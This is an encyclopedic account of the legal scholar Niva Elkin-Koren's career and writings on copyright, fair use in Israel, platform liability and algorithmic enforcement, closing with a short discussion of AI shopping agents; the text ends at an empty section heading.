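# Niva Elkin-Koren: career and main works

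## Legal education and early work on copyright and the internet

Niva Elkin-Koren is an Israeli legal scholar who writes on copyright, online platforms and artificial intelligence. She has been a professor of law at Tel Aviv University since 2020, after twenty-five years at the University of Haifa. She is known for arguing that copyright rules help determine who can take part in culture and public debate, and for her work on what changes when private companies write or apply those rules.

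Elkin-Koren's *Curriculum Vitae*, the fullest official record of her career, lists an LL.B. (a first degree in law) from Tel Aviv University in 1989, an LL.M. (a master's) from Harvard in 1991 and a research doctorate in law from Stanford in 1995. Before Harvard, she did legal internships at IBM's Israeli company and at the law firm Yigal Arnon & Co. The CV lists the doctorate as an S.J.D., and the author's notes to her 1990s articles list the same degree as a J.S.D. Paul Goldstein, a copyright specialist, supervised the thesis, and John Barton and the property theorist Margaret Jane Radin sat on the committee.

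Elkin-Koren's interest in copyright and the internet grew out of her year at Harvard. In 1991, during the Gulf War, missiles were falling on Israel and telephoning home was difficult, so she wrote to her family over Bitnet, an email network that linked universities. Her father, who directed computing services at Ben-Gurion University, printed the whole exchange as a book. She told this story to Claudia Haas in an interview for the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin. By the time she began her doctorate, she said, copyright law "did not make any sense to me anymore", because people had new ways of expressing themselves and passing on their messages. Lawyers had developed copyright doctrine for a world in which copying was expensive and a few firms did most of it. On a network everyone makes copies, because computers have to copy a message to deliver it.

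In 1993 she first titled her thesis "Copyright on the information superhighway", after the popular name for the internet. By 1995 people were talking about cyberspace, so she had to change the title. The finished thesis, *Copyright Reform and Social Change in a Digital Era: A Democratic Approach to Cyberspace*, was 312 pages long.

### The bulletin board operators

Copyright gives the author of an original work, such as a novel, a song or a computer program, the exclusive right to reproduce it, adapt it, distribute copies to the public, and perform or display it publicly. Anyone else needs a licence to do these things. Anyone may use the facts and ideas in a work, and reading it requires no permission. American law also has an exception called fair use, under which a court weighs several factors, such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market, to decide whether an unlicensed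 use is lawful.

Early computer networks raised the question of who should be liable when a user infringes copyright. An online intermediary is a service, such as a host, search engine or social network, that carries or organises material supplied by others. In the early 1990s a common kind was the bulletin board, a computer that people dialled into to read and post messages and files. In *Playboy v. Frena* (1993), a federal court in Florida held a board's operator liable for photographs that users had uploaded, and ruled that his ignorance of them was no defence. The next year, in *Sega v. MAPHIA*, a California court ruled against another operator over copied video games.

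In *Copyright Law and Social Dialogue on the Information Superhighway*, Elkin-Koren (1995) argued against holding bulletin board operators liable for their users' infringements. The argument starts from the premise that copyright exists to benefit the public and that paying authors is a means to that end. A companion article, *The Challenges of Technological Change to Copyright Law*, adds that cyberspace could decentralise the production and spread of knowledge, and that copyright rules should help people take part. Bulletin boards, for example, let readers reply to what they read. But an operator who must pay for users' infringements has reason to control what they post, so a rule aimed at copying also restricts lawful conversation. On this view, if social dialogue is part of copyright's purpose, the law should pursue the person who posted the copy rather than the operator.

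If one of an online bulletin board's thousand users types in a magazine article and posts it, the operator cannot tell from the message whether the user wrote the text, had permission, or was quoting it for criticism as fair use allows. If the operator is liable regardless of what he knows, he can read every message before it appears, restrict posting to people he trusts, or close the board. Each of these burdens the 999 users who copied nothing. He will also tend to delete lawful quotations, because one more message earns him almost nothing, while American law at the time allowed damages of up to $20,000 per work for ordinary infringement. If he is liable only for infringement he knows about, he can wait for a complaint and then check one message.

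There was some evidence that operators would react this way. In *System Operator Liability*, Eric Goldman recounts the 1984 arrest of Thomas Tcimpidis, who ran a board in Los Angeles on which a user had posted stolen telephone credit card numbers. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, but some operators shut their systems down rather than face the risk. Because the case was criminal and did not involve copyright, it supports the premise about incentives only by analogy.

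The Clinton administration's Working Group on Intellectual Property Rights took the opposite position in its White Paper of September 1995. It argued that service providers have a business relationship with their subscribers and may be the only ones able to identify and stop those who infringe. It noted that other businesses that handle infringing copies in good faith are already liable and treat this as a cost of doing business. Providers can also buy insurance or require subscribers to indemnify them, while the copyright owner is just as innocent and has no contract with the subscribers. The Working Group also warned that exempting providers who do not know of infringement would reward them for not finding out. This reasoning is strong against an operator who encouraged the uploads, as in the Sega case, but much weaker against a hobbyist whose board has a thousand active users. *Contributory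 Liability for Access Providers*, a 1997 law review note, reached a position close to Elkin-Koren's on narrower grounds. It favoured liability only for contributory infringement and objected that the bill that followed the White Paper would impose impossible burdens on access providers.

The White Paper also proposed extending the owner's exclusive right of public distribution to online transmission. In *Public/private and copyright reform in cyberspace*, Elkin-Koren (1996) replied that this right depends on a line between public and private that networks blur. Handing a clipping to a friend is private and selling a thousand copies is public, but an email to a list of two hundred acquaintances is hard to classify. She argued that if lawmakers keep using "public" as the boundary, they enlarge the owner's power to exclude without serving the purpose of copyright.

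In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), publishing arms of Scientology sued an internet provider and a small bulletin board over a user's posts. The judge declined to treat either as a direct infringer but left both open to liability if they knew of the infringement and failed to act. According to the reference site Digital Law Online, Congress codified the understanding from such cases in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Under the act's safe harbor, a host has no general duty to monitor. It avoids damages if it did not know of the infringement, does not profit directly from infringement it can control, and acts promptly on complaints. The last condition is the basis of notice and takedown, in which a host removes material after receiving a complaint that it is unlawful.

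The operator in the example therefore doesn't have to monitor his thousand users, which is what Elkin-Koren had wanted. The law gave less protection to the users' dialogue, because a host that receives a complaint is safest if it deletes the post, even if the post is lawful. The user can object and ask for it to be restored. Elkin-Koren (2006) returned to the liability of internet providers in *Making Technology Visible*, when the dispute had moved to peer-to-peer networks. Automated copyright enforcement later became a main subject of her joint research.

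### Copyright as a condition of participation

In *Cyberlaw and Social Change*, whose subtitle is close to that of her thesis, Elkin-Koren (1996) offered the general theory that her bulletin board argument needed. She argues that democracy takes more than elections. People work out what they want by talking with one another, and they do much of that talking through stories, songs and images, many of which have owners. The scope of copyright therefore affects who may rework shared symbols and who can only receive them. Proponents of a reform should have to show how it would affect participation as well as authors' incomes.

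The democratic and economic accounts lead to different conclusions about fair use. In 1982, the legal scholar Wendy Gordon had set out an influential view that fair use exists because some licences, such as one to quote two lines, cost too much to negotiate. *Cyberlaw and Social Change* noted that networks let owners license almost any use at very low cost. Tom Bell, another American law professor, concluded that fair use online should therefore shrink. On the democratic account it should not, because a critic's freedom to quote does not depend on the cost of getting permission.

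The theory leaves open how much access participation requires, and its values can also support strong copyright. Neil Netanel, later one of her co-authors, argued in the same year that copyright serves democracy partly by giving writers an income that does not depend on the state or a patron. But he too treated limits on owners' rights as integral to the system.

### Rules made by contract

If licensing is cheap enough, owners can require every reader to agree to a contract and need copyright much less. This is a form of private ordering, in which contracts, licences or technical design set the rules instead of legislatures and courts. The test case was *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*. ProCD sold telephone listings on CD-ROM, with a licence in the box that forbade buyers to pass them on. The Supreme Court had already held that copyright does not protect such listings. Matthew Zeidenberg copied them,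 and in 1996 a federal appeals court held him to the licence, ruling that he had accepted its terms by using the software.

In *Copyright Policy and the Limits of Freedom of Contract*, Elkin-Koren (1997) illustrated her objection with a cookbook. She argued that the copyright owner can stop others from distributing copies of the recipes but cannot license the right to cook from them, because the owner never had the power to forbid cooking. A contract against cooking would therefore bargain over something that belongs to the reader. Her argument reflects the idea of user rights, which treats permitted uses as rights held by users and not merely as defences to a claim of infringement. This idea was contested at the time, and Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia, denied that copyright law defines any such rights.

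Readers may still sell what is theirs, and supporters of freedom of contract presume that they do so only when it leaves them better off. Elkin-Koren doubted that much bargaining took place, because terms were nearly uniform across sellers and buyers often saw them only after paying. Owners would also refuse to license some uses that copyright law permits, such as parody or taking a program apart to build a competing product.

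She also answered that even a fair bargain harms people outside it. One person's use of information takes nothing from anyone else, and new work grows out of chance encounters with old work. People who must pay each time they look at something have to decide what interests them before they know what is available. She feared that every use would carry a fee and that people who could not afford it would drop out of public debate. Much online material turned out to be free to read, a possibility Eric Schlachter had raised in the same volume of the journal. Her point about standard terms has held up better, since hardly anyone negotiates a website's terms.

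In *Copyrights in Cyberspace* (1998), Elkin-Koren addressed the wider case for private ordering. Its economic defenders held that buyers and sellers know their own wants better than a legislature does, that statutes lag behind technology, and that a seller who can restrict uses can charge light users less. David Johnson and David Post argued on grounds of legitimacy that states should enforce the rules that private actors online make for themselves. Elkin-Koren replied that a standard contract attached to every copy reaches as widely as a statute, and she called it "private legislation", a phrase Friedrich Kessler had coined in 1943. An ordinary contract binds only the people who made it, but when software shuts out everyone who has not clicked "accept", the terms apply to everyone, as property rights do. She argued that the limits lawmakers place on copyright should therefore apply to the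 contract too, especially as the sellers who write it expect state courts to enforce it.

### Creative Commons

The same objection is harder to make when contracts are meant to give works away. Creative Commons, a non-profit founded in 2001 with the law professor Lawrence Lessig as its leading figure, offers authors free ready-made licences. An author can require credit, forbid commercial use, forbid adaptations, or choose "Share Alike", which requires anyone who adapts the work to release the result on the same terms. Elkin-Koren thought the aim was worthy but doubted the method. She published her critique in the *Fordham Law Review* as *What Contracts Cannot Do* (2005), which Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Niva Elkin-Koren* lists as *What Contracts Can't Do*. She then published a shorter version, *Exploring Creative Commons* (2006).

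She first criticised Creative Commons for what she called "ideological fuzziness". Free software programmers had debated and agreed on a definition of freedom, then written it into one standard licence, the GPL. Creative Commons let each author choose a licence, so the only principle its licences shared was that owners decide how their works are used. Early figures gave her some reason to worry about those decisions. About a third of the licences forbade any adaptation. Another third or so were the most popular single licence, which forbade commercial use and required adaptations to carry the same terms. The figures came from counting web links to each licence through Yahoo's search engine. She listed the method's faults, including duplicates and links from pages that only discussed a licence.

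She also expected the licences to change habits. People had been posting text and pictures without asserting any rights, on the tacit understanding that others could reuse them non-commercially. She thought an easy licensing tool might lead them to see each snapshot as an asset. She offered no measurement of this effect. An obvious objection is that the law already reserved all rights in those posts, so anyone who relied on the tacit understanding took a risk that a licence removes.

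Share Alike achieves little unless it binds people who never dealt with the author. Yet if courts enforce one-sided terms against third parties for Creative Commons, they also help companies like ProCD. *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) later eased this dilemma. In that case a federal appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe the copyright itself. An author can then rely on copyright against strangers, but a seller of telephone listings cannot, because copyright does not protect the listings.

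The variety of licences can also create conflicts. A film-maker who wants to combine a Share Alike song with footage under the non-commercial version of Share Alike cannot comply with both, since each licence requires its own terms for the result. AcaWiki's summary of the 2005 article *What Contracts Can't Do* also reports Elkin-Koren's doubt that a commons built on contracts can last for generations, as ownership changes hands and becomes uncertain.

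Lessig commented on a draft of the paper, and Creative Commons includes it in its list of scholarship and critique. The published defences are more general. In *Re-crafting a Public Domain*, Lessig wrote that reformers were "too wedded to pre-digital truths" and must get used to recommending strategies they had once rightly condemned. Fitzgerald (2010), in *Creative commons*, stressed that the licences are voluntary and warned against rejecting them without further investigation, but the owner's free choice was what troubled Elkin-Koren. Open Future's *Straw Men and Weak Reeds*, an answer to other critics, denies that the movement rested on naive libertarianism. Elkin-Koren had found Creative Commons' slogans somewhat libertarian, but she objected to what the licences allow owners to do, whatever the founders believed.

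She proposed a standard licence with a predictable set of permissions and, in the long run, reform of copyright law. By 2011 Creative Commons had taken a small step towards such a licence. It had withdrawn its separate licences for sampling music but kept the options to forbid commercial use and adaptation.

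## University of Haifa: the law and technology center, the deanship and fair use in Israel

Elkin-Koren joined the University of Haifa as a lecturer in law in 1995, the year she finished her doctorate. According to Tel Aviv University, she became a senior lecturer with tenure in 2000 and an associate professor in 2004. She was vice dean of the law faculty from 2005 to 2009 and dean from 2009 to 2012. She then became a full professor and stayed until she moved to Tel Aviv in 2020.

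### The centers and the clinic

In 2003 Elkin-Koren and Michael Birnhack, a colleague who works on privacy and intellectual property, founded the Haifa Center for Law and Technology, the first center in Israel to study law and technology. Tel Aviv University calls her the founding director, from 2003 to 2019, while the Haifa center's page *Prof. Michael Birnhack* (2026) credits them both as co-founders. The Shamgar Center in Tel Aviv, which Elkin-Koren now directs, also calls him a former co-director of the Haifa center on its page *Prof. Michael Birnhack*. He left Haifa in 2007, so she ran the Haifa center without him for most of those sixteen years.

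The University of Haifa's *The Haifa Center for Law and Technology* describes a research institute that also holds conferences and workshops for judges, policymakers and academics. Its courses include intellectual property, cybersecurity and online dispute resolution. Elkin-Koren founded a master's program in law and technology in 2006 and directed it until 2020. Her CV also lists an international master's program in patent law from 2008 to 2013 but doesn't give her title in it.

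Students did much of the public work through a legal clinic, an annual course in which they take on real projects. According to the University of Haifa's *Law, Technology & Cyber Clinic*, they advised the National Library on digitising its collections, including "orphan" works, whose owners nobody can find. They also wrote position papers on practical questions, such as when a publisher must credit a photographer, and joined a European network that gave legal advice to start-ups too young to afford a lawyer. The clinic also maintained the Israeli Creative Commons website, updated the licences and studied what "commercial use" means in the non-commercial ones. Elkin-Koren's center hosted the project, although she had criticised the Creative Commons licences in 2005.

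A second center, the Center for Cyber, Law and Policy, followed in 2017. Israel's National Cyber Bureau, a government body set up in 2011 to prepare the country for cyberattacks, chose Haifa to lead it. The center was to bring lawyers together with computer and social scientists. In the University of Haifa's *At the Intersection of Law, National Security, Civil Liberties & Technology*, Elkin-Koren said that weak legal standards disrupt the safeguards against surveillance by governments and companies and hold back innovation. Tel Aviv University's record lists her as the center's founding director until 2019, but the Haifa law faculty's profile *Niva Elkin-Koren* (2018) calls her co-director.

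### Posts outside Haifa

Elkin-Koren has been an affiliated fellow of Yale's Information Society Project since 2004 and a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society since 2013. In an interview for the Berkman Center's *Meet members of the 2013-2014 Berkman Community* (2013), she said she hoped to "brainstorm and try out some new ideas" with its scholars and activists. Her main visiting professorships were at New York University (2004–05 and 2010), UCLA (2013), and Harvard and Columbia (both 2017).

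She also chairs the scientific advisory council of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. The Haifa profile listed the post in January 2018, and HIIG's *Niva Elkin-Koren, Prof. Ph.D* still listed it in August 2026.

### The books with Eli Salzberger

In her early articles, Elkin-Koren had argued with economists about copyright from outside their field. With Eli Salzberger, a Haifa law professor who specialises in the economic analysis of law, she examined the economists' method. Scholars in that field judge legal rules by their effects on costs and incentives, and usually justify state intervention by pointing to a market failure, such as a monopoly or buyers who lack information.

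*Law, Economics and Cyberspace* (2004) argues that the internet changes the conditions these models assume, so scholars have to revise the models before applying them online. For instance, copying becomes almost free, and software can shut out people who have not paid. The models also tend to treat technology as fixed, but law influences what people build. If courts hold the operator of a central file index liable, programmers have a reason to design a network without a central index.

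*The Law and Economics of Intellectual Property in the Digital Age* (2012) argues that the literature contains several economic approaches to intellectual property, which rest on different assumptions and all need adjusting to digital conditions. If copyright exists to get works made, for example, it should give authors only enough protection to induce them to create. If it exists so that one owner can manage a work efficiently, the owner should keep control long after the work has earned back its cost. A policymaker's economic argument for stronger copyright therefore depends on which approach they have chosen.

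### Section 19 and user rights

While Elkin-Koren was vice dean, Israel replaced its copyright statute. Until 2008 the country applied Britain's Copyright Act of 1911, a legacy of the Mandate. Its "fair dealing" exception covered only private study, research, criticism, review and newspaper summary.

The Israeli Supreme Court had already loosened this list in *Geva v. Walt Disney* (1993). The cartoonist Dudu Geva had drawn "Moby Duck", a near copy of Donald Duck in a hat that kibbutz members used to wear. The court read "criticism" broadly enough to include parody and satire. It then applied the four factors of American fair use and ruled that Geva's use was not fair.

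Section 19 of the Copyright Law 2007 turned this mixture into a statute. It permits fair use for purposes "such as" private study, research, criticism, review, journalistic reporting, quotation, and teaching and examination by an educational institution. To decide whether a use is fair, a court considers four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use
- the character of the work
- how much of the work the user took, in quantity and in importance
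- the effect on the work's value and potential market

The Minister of Justice may also issue regulations that define certain uses as fair, but had issued none by 2020.

The wording is close to that of the American statute, but Elkin-Koren and Netanel explain in *Transplanting Fair Use Across the Globe* (2020) that an Israeli court must first find that the purpose is on the list or resembles something on it. If not, the user loses before the court reaches the four factors. American courts treat their list only as examples and weigh the purpose along with the other factors.

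In *The New Frontiers of User Rights*, Elkin-Koren (2016) urged courts to treat fair use as a user right. The difference between a right and a defence matters most to people who never reach a court. A defence helps a lecturer whom a publisher has sued, but it does little for one whose university refuses to put a chapter on the course website because it fears a suit. If that lecturer has a right to use the chapter, she has grounds to demand that the university allow it.

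In the Berkman Center interview, she gave a practical reason for protecting educational use: teachers need to respond to events and choose materials spontaneously, which they cannot do if they must clear the rights months before classes begin. But a right that depends on four factors is hard to use without a lawyer. She pointed to a lawsuit by academic publishers against Georgia State University. The trial court needed 350 pages to decide 75 of 99 claims, while university staff handle thousands of items.

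### The universities' code

Elkin-Koren wanted the universities to agree in advance on which uses they considered fair. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, names her as a co-founder of the alliance of Israeli institutions that drafted the code. The legal clinics of Haifa and the College of Management ran the project, and representatives of most Israeli universities and colleges took part in the drafting forum. She described the process in *Fair Use Best Practices for Higher Education Institutions* (2010), written with Orit Fischman Afori, a copyright scholar at the College of Management, and two others.

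The Forum of Accessible Education's *Code of Best Practices for Use of Works in Teaching and Research* sets out when a lecturer may put copyrighted material on a course website. For example, a history lecturer might want her forty students to read a journal article and 45 pages of a 250-page book, and to look at a newspaper photograph. Under a shorter version, the Accessible Education Forum's *Code of Best Practice*, she signs a declaration that the course requires all three, then checks whether lawful copies are free online. If the article's author has posted a final draft, the lecturer should send students to it. The library must have lawful access to a copy of the book. Only enrolled students and university staff may open the files, and only until the exams are over. The lecturer also credits the authors and the photographer.

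The 45 pages are 18% of the book, which is under the code's guideline of about one-fifth. She may use the article and the photograph whole. The code does not forbid using 100 pages, but she would have to ask a person or committee appointed by the university, who would weigh all the factors. Her case is weaker if the book is a textbook, because students would otherwise buy it. The same limits apply to printed course readers, which the university must sell at cost.

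In *Fair Use for Education*, a Harvard talk (announced in Elkin-Koren, 2012), she warned that a minimum in such guidelines can turn into a ceiling. The drafters tried to prevent this by calling one-fifth the least that the law permits, but a cautious librarian may still treat it as the limit.

The forum's members were academic institutions, so the code shows what one side considered fair. In December 2013, the Hebrew University settled a lawsuit by two publishers, Schocken and the Bialik Institute, and the terms are better evidence that the figure was reasonable. Law.co.il's *Unprecedented settlement in Israel clearly delineates fair digital use* (2013) reports that the publishers accepted 20% of a book, or a whole article, as fair use without payment. The university paid them 300,000 shekels (about $85,000), which Law.co.il interpreted as compensation for past copying. Both sides presented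 the result as a success. *Haaretz*, a newspaper affiliated with Schocken, emphasised the payment, while the universities' forum called the settlement a "historic landmark".

The agreement covered only two publishers and left out e-books. It ran for four years, and if the parties did not renew it, neither side could treat its terms as a precedent. No court had approved the figure of one-fifth.

### Codes as a benchmark for courts

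A court may later disagree with the code a lecturer has followed. In *Taking Users' Rights to the Next Level*, Elkin-Koren and Fischman Afori (2014) proposed that courts use such codes as a benchmark. Lawmakers had been choosing between open standards, which adapt to new technology, and precise rules, which people can follow. Elkin-Koren and Fischman Afori wanted to keep the open standard and let communities of users develop precise rules within it.

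Under their "Pragmatist Approach", a court would ask whether the user had reasonably complied with a code, instead of deciding every time whether the use was fair. They suggested that courts could do this under existing doctrines that limit the liability of people who behaved reasonably or of "innocent infringers", who had no reason to suspect an infringement. The lecturer with the 45 pages could then escape liability even if the judge would have allowed only 30.

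The Pragmatist Approach would avoid a problem that arose in the Georgia State case. The trial judge had used a threshold of one chapter or 10% of a book, but in 2014 an appeals court required a separate analysis of each work. A judge who follows the approach can leave open whether the use was fair and still protect a user who acted carefully.

A publisher could fairly object that users would be writing the standard by which courts judge them. Elkin-Koren made much the same complaint about private ordering in the 1990s, when sellers were writing the rules. The cases differ somewhat, because a seller's licence takes away uses that the law allows, whereas a code only interprets the law, and a judge can reject an unreasonable one. But the objection suggests that courts should give more weight to a code when publishers have accepted its terms, as two did in the Hebrew University settlement.

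### The first decade of rulings

American copyright industries had expected Israeli courts to be too generous to users. The International Intellectual Property Alliance, which represents American film, music, software and publishing associations, regularly asks the US Trade Representative to act against countries that it thinks protect copyright poorly. In 2007 it warned that Israelis might see section 19 as "a free ticket to copy", with "disastrous consequences". It argued that Israeli judges lacked the many years of precedent that guided American judges. Israel replied that its statute was "virtually identical" to the American one and that its courts would find American cases persuasive.

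Elkin-Koren tested both predictions with Neil Netanel, who had also written on copyright and democracy in the 1990s and was by then at UCLA. They collected every reported Israeli ruling on fair use from May 2008 to May 2018, 55 in all, and recorded the outcome and the court's reasons. They did the same for 185 American rulings from the same decade. The study appeared in the *Hastings Law Journal* in 2021.

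| | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings | 55 | 185 |
| Court accepted fair use | 16 (29%) | 90 (49%) |
| Court rejected fair use | 39 (71%) | 75 (41%) |
| Court accepted fair use after finding the use commercial | under 10% | about 50% |

The remaining American rulings were mixed or left facts for a later hearing. Israeli judges had therefore been stricter than American ones, contrary to the industry's warning. Israel's prediction was also mostly wrong, since only two of the 55 rulings cited any American fair use precedent. American law still had some indirect influence through *Geva*, which Israeli courts continued to follow.

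The two countries' courts also gave different reasons. American judges mostly ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning it adds new expression or serves a different purpose from the original. They considered this in almost 97% of the American rulings, while the word appears in only eight Israeli rulings. Israeli judges cared much more about whether the author was credited. They found that the defendant had failed to credit the author properly in 22 cases, and rejected fair use in 21 of them. Section 19 does not mention credit, which Israeli law protects through a separate right of the author.

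Part of the difference may be due to judges applying the closed list of 1911 out of habit. In 19 rulings the court found that the defendant's purpose was not on the statutory list, and the defendant lost in 17 of them. The court did not discuss in any of the 19 whether the purpose resembled a listed one, although the words "such as" call for that comparison. The judges may also have considered the question without writing about it.

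The gap in success rates is weaker evidence than it first appears that Israeli law is stricter. Elkin-Koren and Netanel read the 39 unsuccessful Israeli claims and judged that American courts would have rejected most of them too. Differences in legal costs and damages can also change which disputes go to trial. The American rate was also unstable, falling from 64% in the two years to May 2016 to about 36% in the next two. With only 55 Israeli rulings, Elkin-Koren and Netanel could show which findings were associated with a win or a loss, but could not separate the effects of those findings.

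Court rulings also do not show whether Israelis copied more after 2008, because someone who copies a film and is never sued does not appear in the data. This limits the study because the industry's warning was about how "the community" would see section 19. The study is still good evidence against the claim that judges without American experience will excuse almost anything.

The Supreme Court moved closer to the American approach in August 2019, after the study period. Nestlé, the owner of Nespresso, had sued a small Israeli coffee company over television advertisements that mocked Nespresso's own, which starred George Clooney. The court found the parody transformative and fair even though its purpose was to sell coffee. It held that commercial purpose should count for less than transformation, and that authors who want credit should rely on their separate right to it. But it still required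 a use to pass the purpose test first. Elkin-Koren and Netanel left open whether lower courts would become more generous.

By then Elkin-Koren doubted that courts alone could secure user rights. In *The New Frontiers of User Rights*, she had compared Israeli court cases with notice and takedown. She concluded that a fair use statute was not enough, and that designers should build fair use into the systems that enforce copyright online.

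## Joint research on platforms, algorithms and law enforcement

Elkin-Koren's call to build fair use into enforcement systems grew out of joint research that began in 2003. In 1995 she had argued that liability would push bulletin board operators to censor their users. The joint research deals with much larger companies that police their users on behalf of governments, copyright owners or themselves, usually without court review.

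### The invisible handshake

Birnhack and Elkin-Koren (2003) argued in *The Invisible Handshake* that governments had found a way to police the internet through private companies. Many writers in the 1990s had expected the internet to weaken the state, because a network without borders or a central command is hard to police. In their account, governments left the network to the market, and a few service providers, search engines and online sellers came to control the points through which most users pass. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, governments began using these companies for surveillance and law enforcement. The "invisible handshake" is this cooperation, whether voluntary or required by law.

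A service provider is useful to the police because it has a known address, keeps records of what its subscribers do, and operates across borders. The provider may want help against fraud and piracy, or good relations with the authorities. At a conference on cybercrime, eBay's director of law enforcement relations offered to give officials information on request, without a subpoena. eBay also owned the payment service PayPal, so it held financial records as well as names, addresses and bidding histories.

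Birnhack and Elkin-Koren gave the example of agents who suspect someone in Virginia of plotting to bomb a café in Atlanta. In the past the agents would have had to persuade a judge they had probable cause. Now they can ask the internet provider AOL for everything it has on the suspect, and if AOL agrees, no judge considers the request.

The suspect may never learn that AOL cooperated, and has little recourse even if they do. A suit against the government is difficult because the government compelled nobody, so there is no order or statute to challenge. A suit against AOL is difficult because the American Constitution restrains the state, not private companies. The suspect's contract with AOL may not mention the matter, or a statute may give AOL immunity. Courts do sometimes treat a private company as a "state actor", and Birnhack and Elkin-Koren thought courts might do so when the government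 forces a provider to help. They were much less sure that courts would do so when a provider volunteers, which leaves the suspect with less constitutional protection in those cases.

The article gives a clearer picture of what the law permitted than of how often officials used it. Its few figures concern libraries. In a survey of 1,020 American public libraries in early 2002, 85 said the FBI had approached them. In a later survey of 1,503 libraries, 4.1% reported receiving requests about patrons in connection with September 11.

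Birnhack and Elkin-Koren kept working on related questions. Birnhack (2026) lists a three-year grant from the Israel Science Foundation, beginning in 2004, to study the privacy practices of Israeli websites, and a 2021 conference on public-private enforcement online. *Governance by Proxy* (Elkin-Koren and Haber, 2016) is about laws that let agencies obtain information from intermediaries in the name of cybersecurity. *Transparency in the Digital Environment* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Elkin-Koren, 2020) is about governments that remove speech through platforms. Israel's freedom of information law is based on the assumption that citizens can restrain officials by asking them for information, which is harder when the officials act through a private company's servers and data.

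In 2021 the Israeli Supreme Court accepted an arrangement in which a state unit asks platforms to take down harmful content and the platforms comply voluntarily. According to the Library of Congress' *Israel* (2021), Justice Melcer suggested that the state consider detailed legislation and that a review mechanism might supervise the unit after the fact. The court recognised the lack of oversight but allowed the procedure to continue without requiring the state to fix it.

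### Why disclosing the code is not enough

Elkin-Koren studied algorithmic enforcement with Maayan Perel, a legal scholar at Netanya Academic College. Algorithmic enforcement is the use of software to detect, block or remove material said to break the law or a platform's rules. Copyright owners were among the first to automate their dealings with platforms. They use software to send takedown requests, and platforms use their own software to respond.

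In their first joint article, published in 2016, they argued that a platform that finds and removes infringing files acts as both police and judge. They said it should have to justify its choices, answer for them and take responsibility for its mistakes. They divided this accountability into transparency, due process and public oversight. If a platform removes a lecturer's clip, for example, transparency lets her find out what triggered the removal, due process lets her contest it, and public oversight lets outsiders check whether the system keeps removing lectures.

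In *Black Box Tinkering*, Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017) thought platforms would do little to meet this demand by publishing their code. Most people cannot read code, and there would be too much of it to check. A learning system also changes with the data it receives, so the code published last month may not explain why something was removed today. Even a programmer who understood a matching program could not tell from its code which recordings copyright owners had put in its reference library.

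They proposed that the public test the systems from outside, which they called "black box tinkering". In 2013 their team uploaded specially made clips to Israeli video and image sites and followed each from upload to removal. The clips came in pairs, such as the team's own footage with copyrighted music and, as a control, the same footage without the music. A university ethics committee approved the experiment, and the team told the platforms about it at the end.

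| | Video sites | Image sites |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered material at upload | 25% | 10% |
| Removed infringing material after a notice | 50% | 12.5% |
| Told the uploader about a removal | 100% | 11% |

Some sites also removed non-infringing clips. At a 2017 conference covered by the intellectual property blog The IPKat (2017), Perel said the platforms had followed no uniform practice. The percentages probably describe a small number of sites, since 12.5% could be one site in eight. That sample is enough to show that how an upload was treated depended heavily on where the user posted it, but too small to estimate how often Israeli platforms made mistakes.

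Tinkering has legal risks too, because a test upload may breach a platform's terms of use. An outsider who finds an error also cannot make the platform correct it. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) also argues that disclosure cannot replace oversight, but calls for independent auditors with authority to inspect proprietary models, compulsory reporting of adverse outcomes and a right for individuals to challenge decisions. Leerssen's *Outside the Black Box* (2024) examines a similar shift in the European Union's Digital Services Act, from explaining algorithms to making platforms observable.

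### Who uses notice and takedown

Tinkering shows how platforms respond to a complaint but not who complains or why. In *Behind the Scenes of Online Copyright Enforcement* (2018), the legal scholar Sharon Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren studied a random sample of 9,890 real removal requests that Google Search had received about Israeli web addresses between May and October 2013. They took the requests from Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices, and coded each one by sender, target and type of complaint.

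About 66% of the requests (some 6,500) had nothing to do with copyright infringement. Most of the complaints were about material that the sender considered inaccurate, defamatory or misleading. People were using a copyright procedure to protect their reputations, presumably because it was quick and the search engine had good reason to comply. Of the copyright requests, 87% were about software, and Microsoft was the most active sender.

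The procedure often failed copyright owners as well. In 85% of cases the infringing material was still on the original page after Google had removed the link. Large companies preferred to write to one global search engine rather than pursue many local hosts. About 10% of the removals rested on questionable grounds, but the researchers found no counter-notices (formal objections by users) in the sample, so the right to object corrected none of these removals. Some users may not have known about the removal or may have agreed with it.

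These proportions are unlikely to hold today. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Google Search processed more than five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, up from 250,000 a year about fifteen years earlier. A single automated sender, Link-Busters, caused most of the spike, and many of the reported addresses had never been in Google's index. Reputation complaints probably make up a much smaller share of that total, although their number may have grown.

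### Software that shops

Elkin-Koren also studied software that acts for individuals. In *Algorithmic Consumers* (2017), she and Michal Gal, a competition law scholar at Haifa, considered programs that choose a product, negotiate the terms and pay for it. Most earlier legal writing on commercial algorithms dealt with those that sellers use.

Suppose a household lets such a program buy its laundry detergent. The program predicts from past use that the box will be empty in nine days. The usual shop charges 40 shekels and another charges 34 with delivery. The program then joins 500 other households' programs in a bulk order, gets the price down to 30 and pays, without anyone in the household having seen an advertisement or a package.

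If many people buy through such programs, sellers gain less from branding and shelf position and have to compete on price and on qualities that software can measure. Buyers who pool their orders gain bargaining power. But the household also gives up some control and may not notice if the program misjudges what it wants. If the company behind the program takes a commission from the usual shop, the household may never hear of the 34-shekel offer. Gal and Elkin-Koren worried that a few suppliers of these programs could come to control sellers' access to consumers.

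The shopping agents of 2025 matched only part of this description. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that American ChatGPT users could buy from Etsy sellers inside the chat, but the user still chose the product and confirmed the payment. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market released in November, buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, even when a better one was available. A seller could therefore win by answering fast, without the competition on price and quality that Gal and Elkin-Koren had hoped for. Companies were already fighting over access, and in the same month Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users.

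### Contesting algorithms

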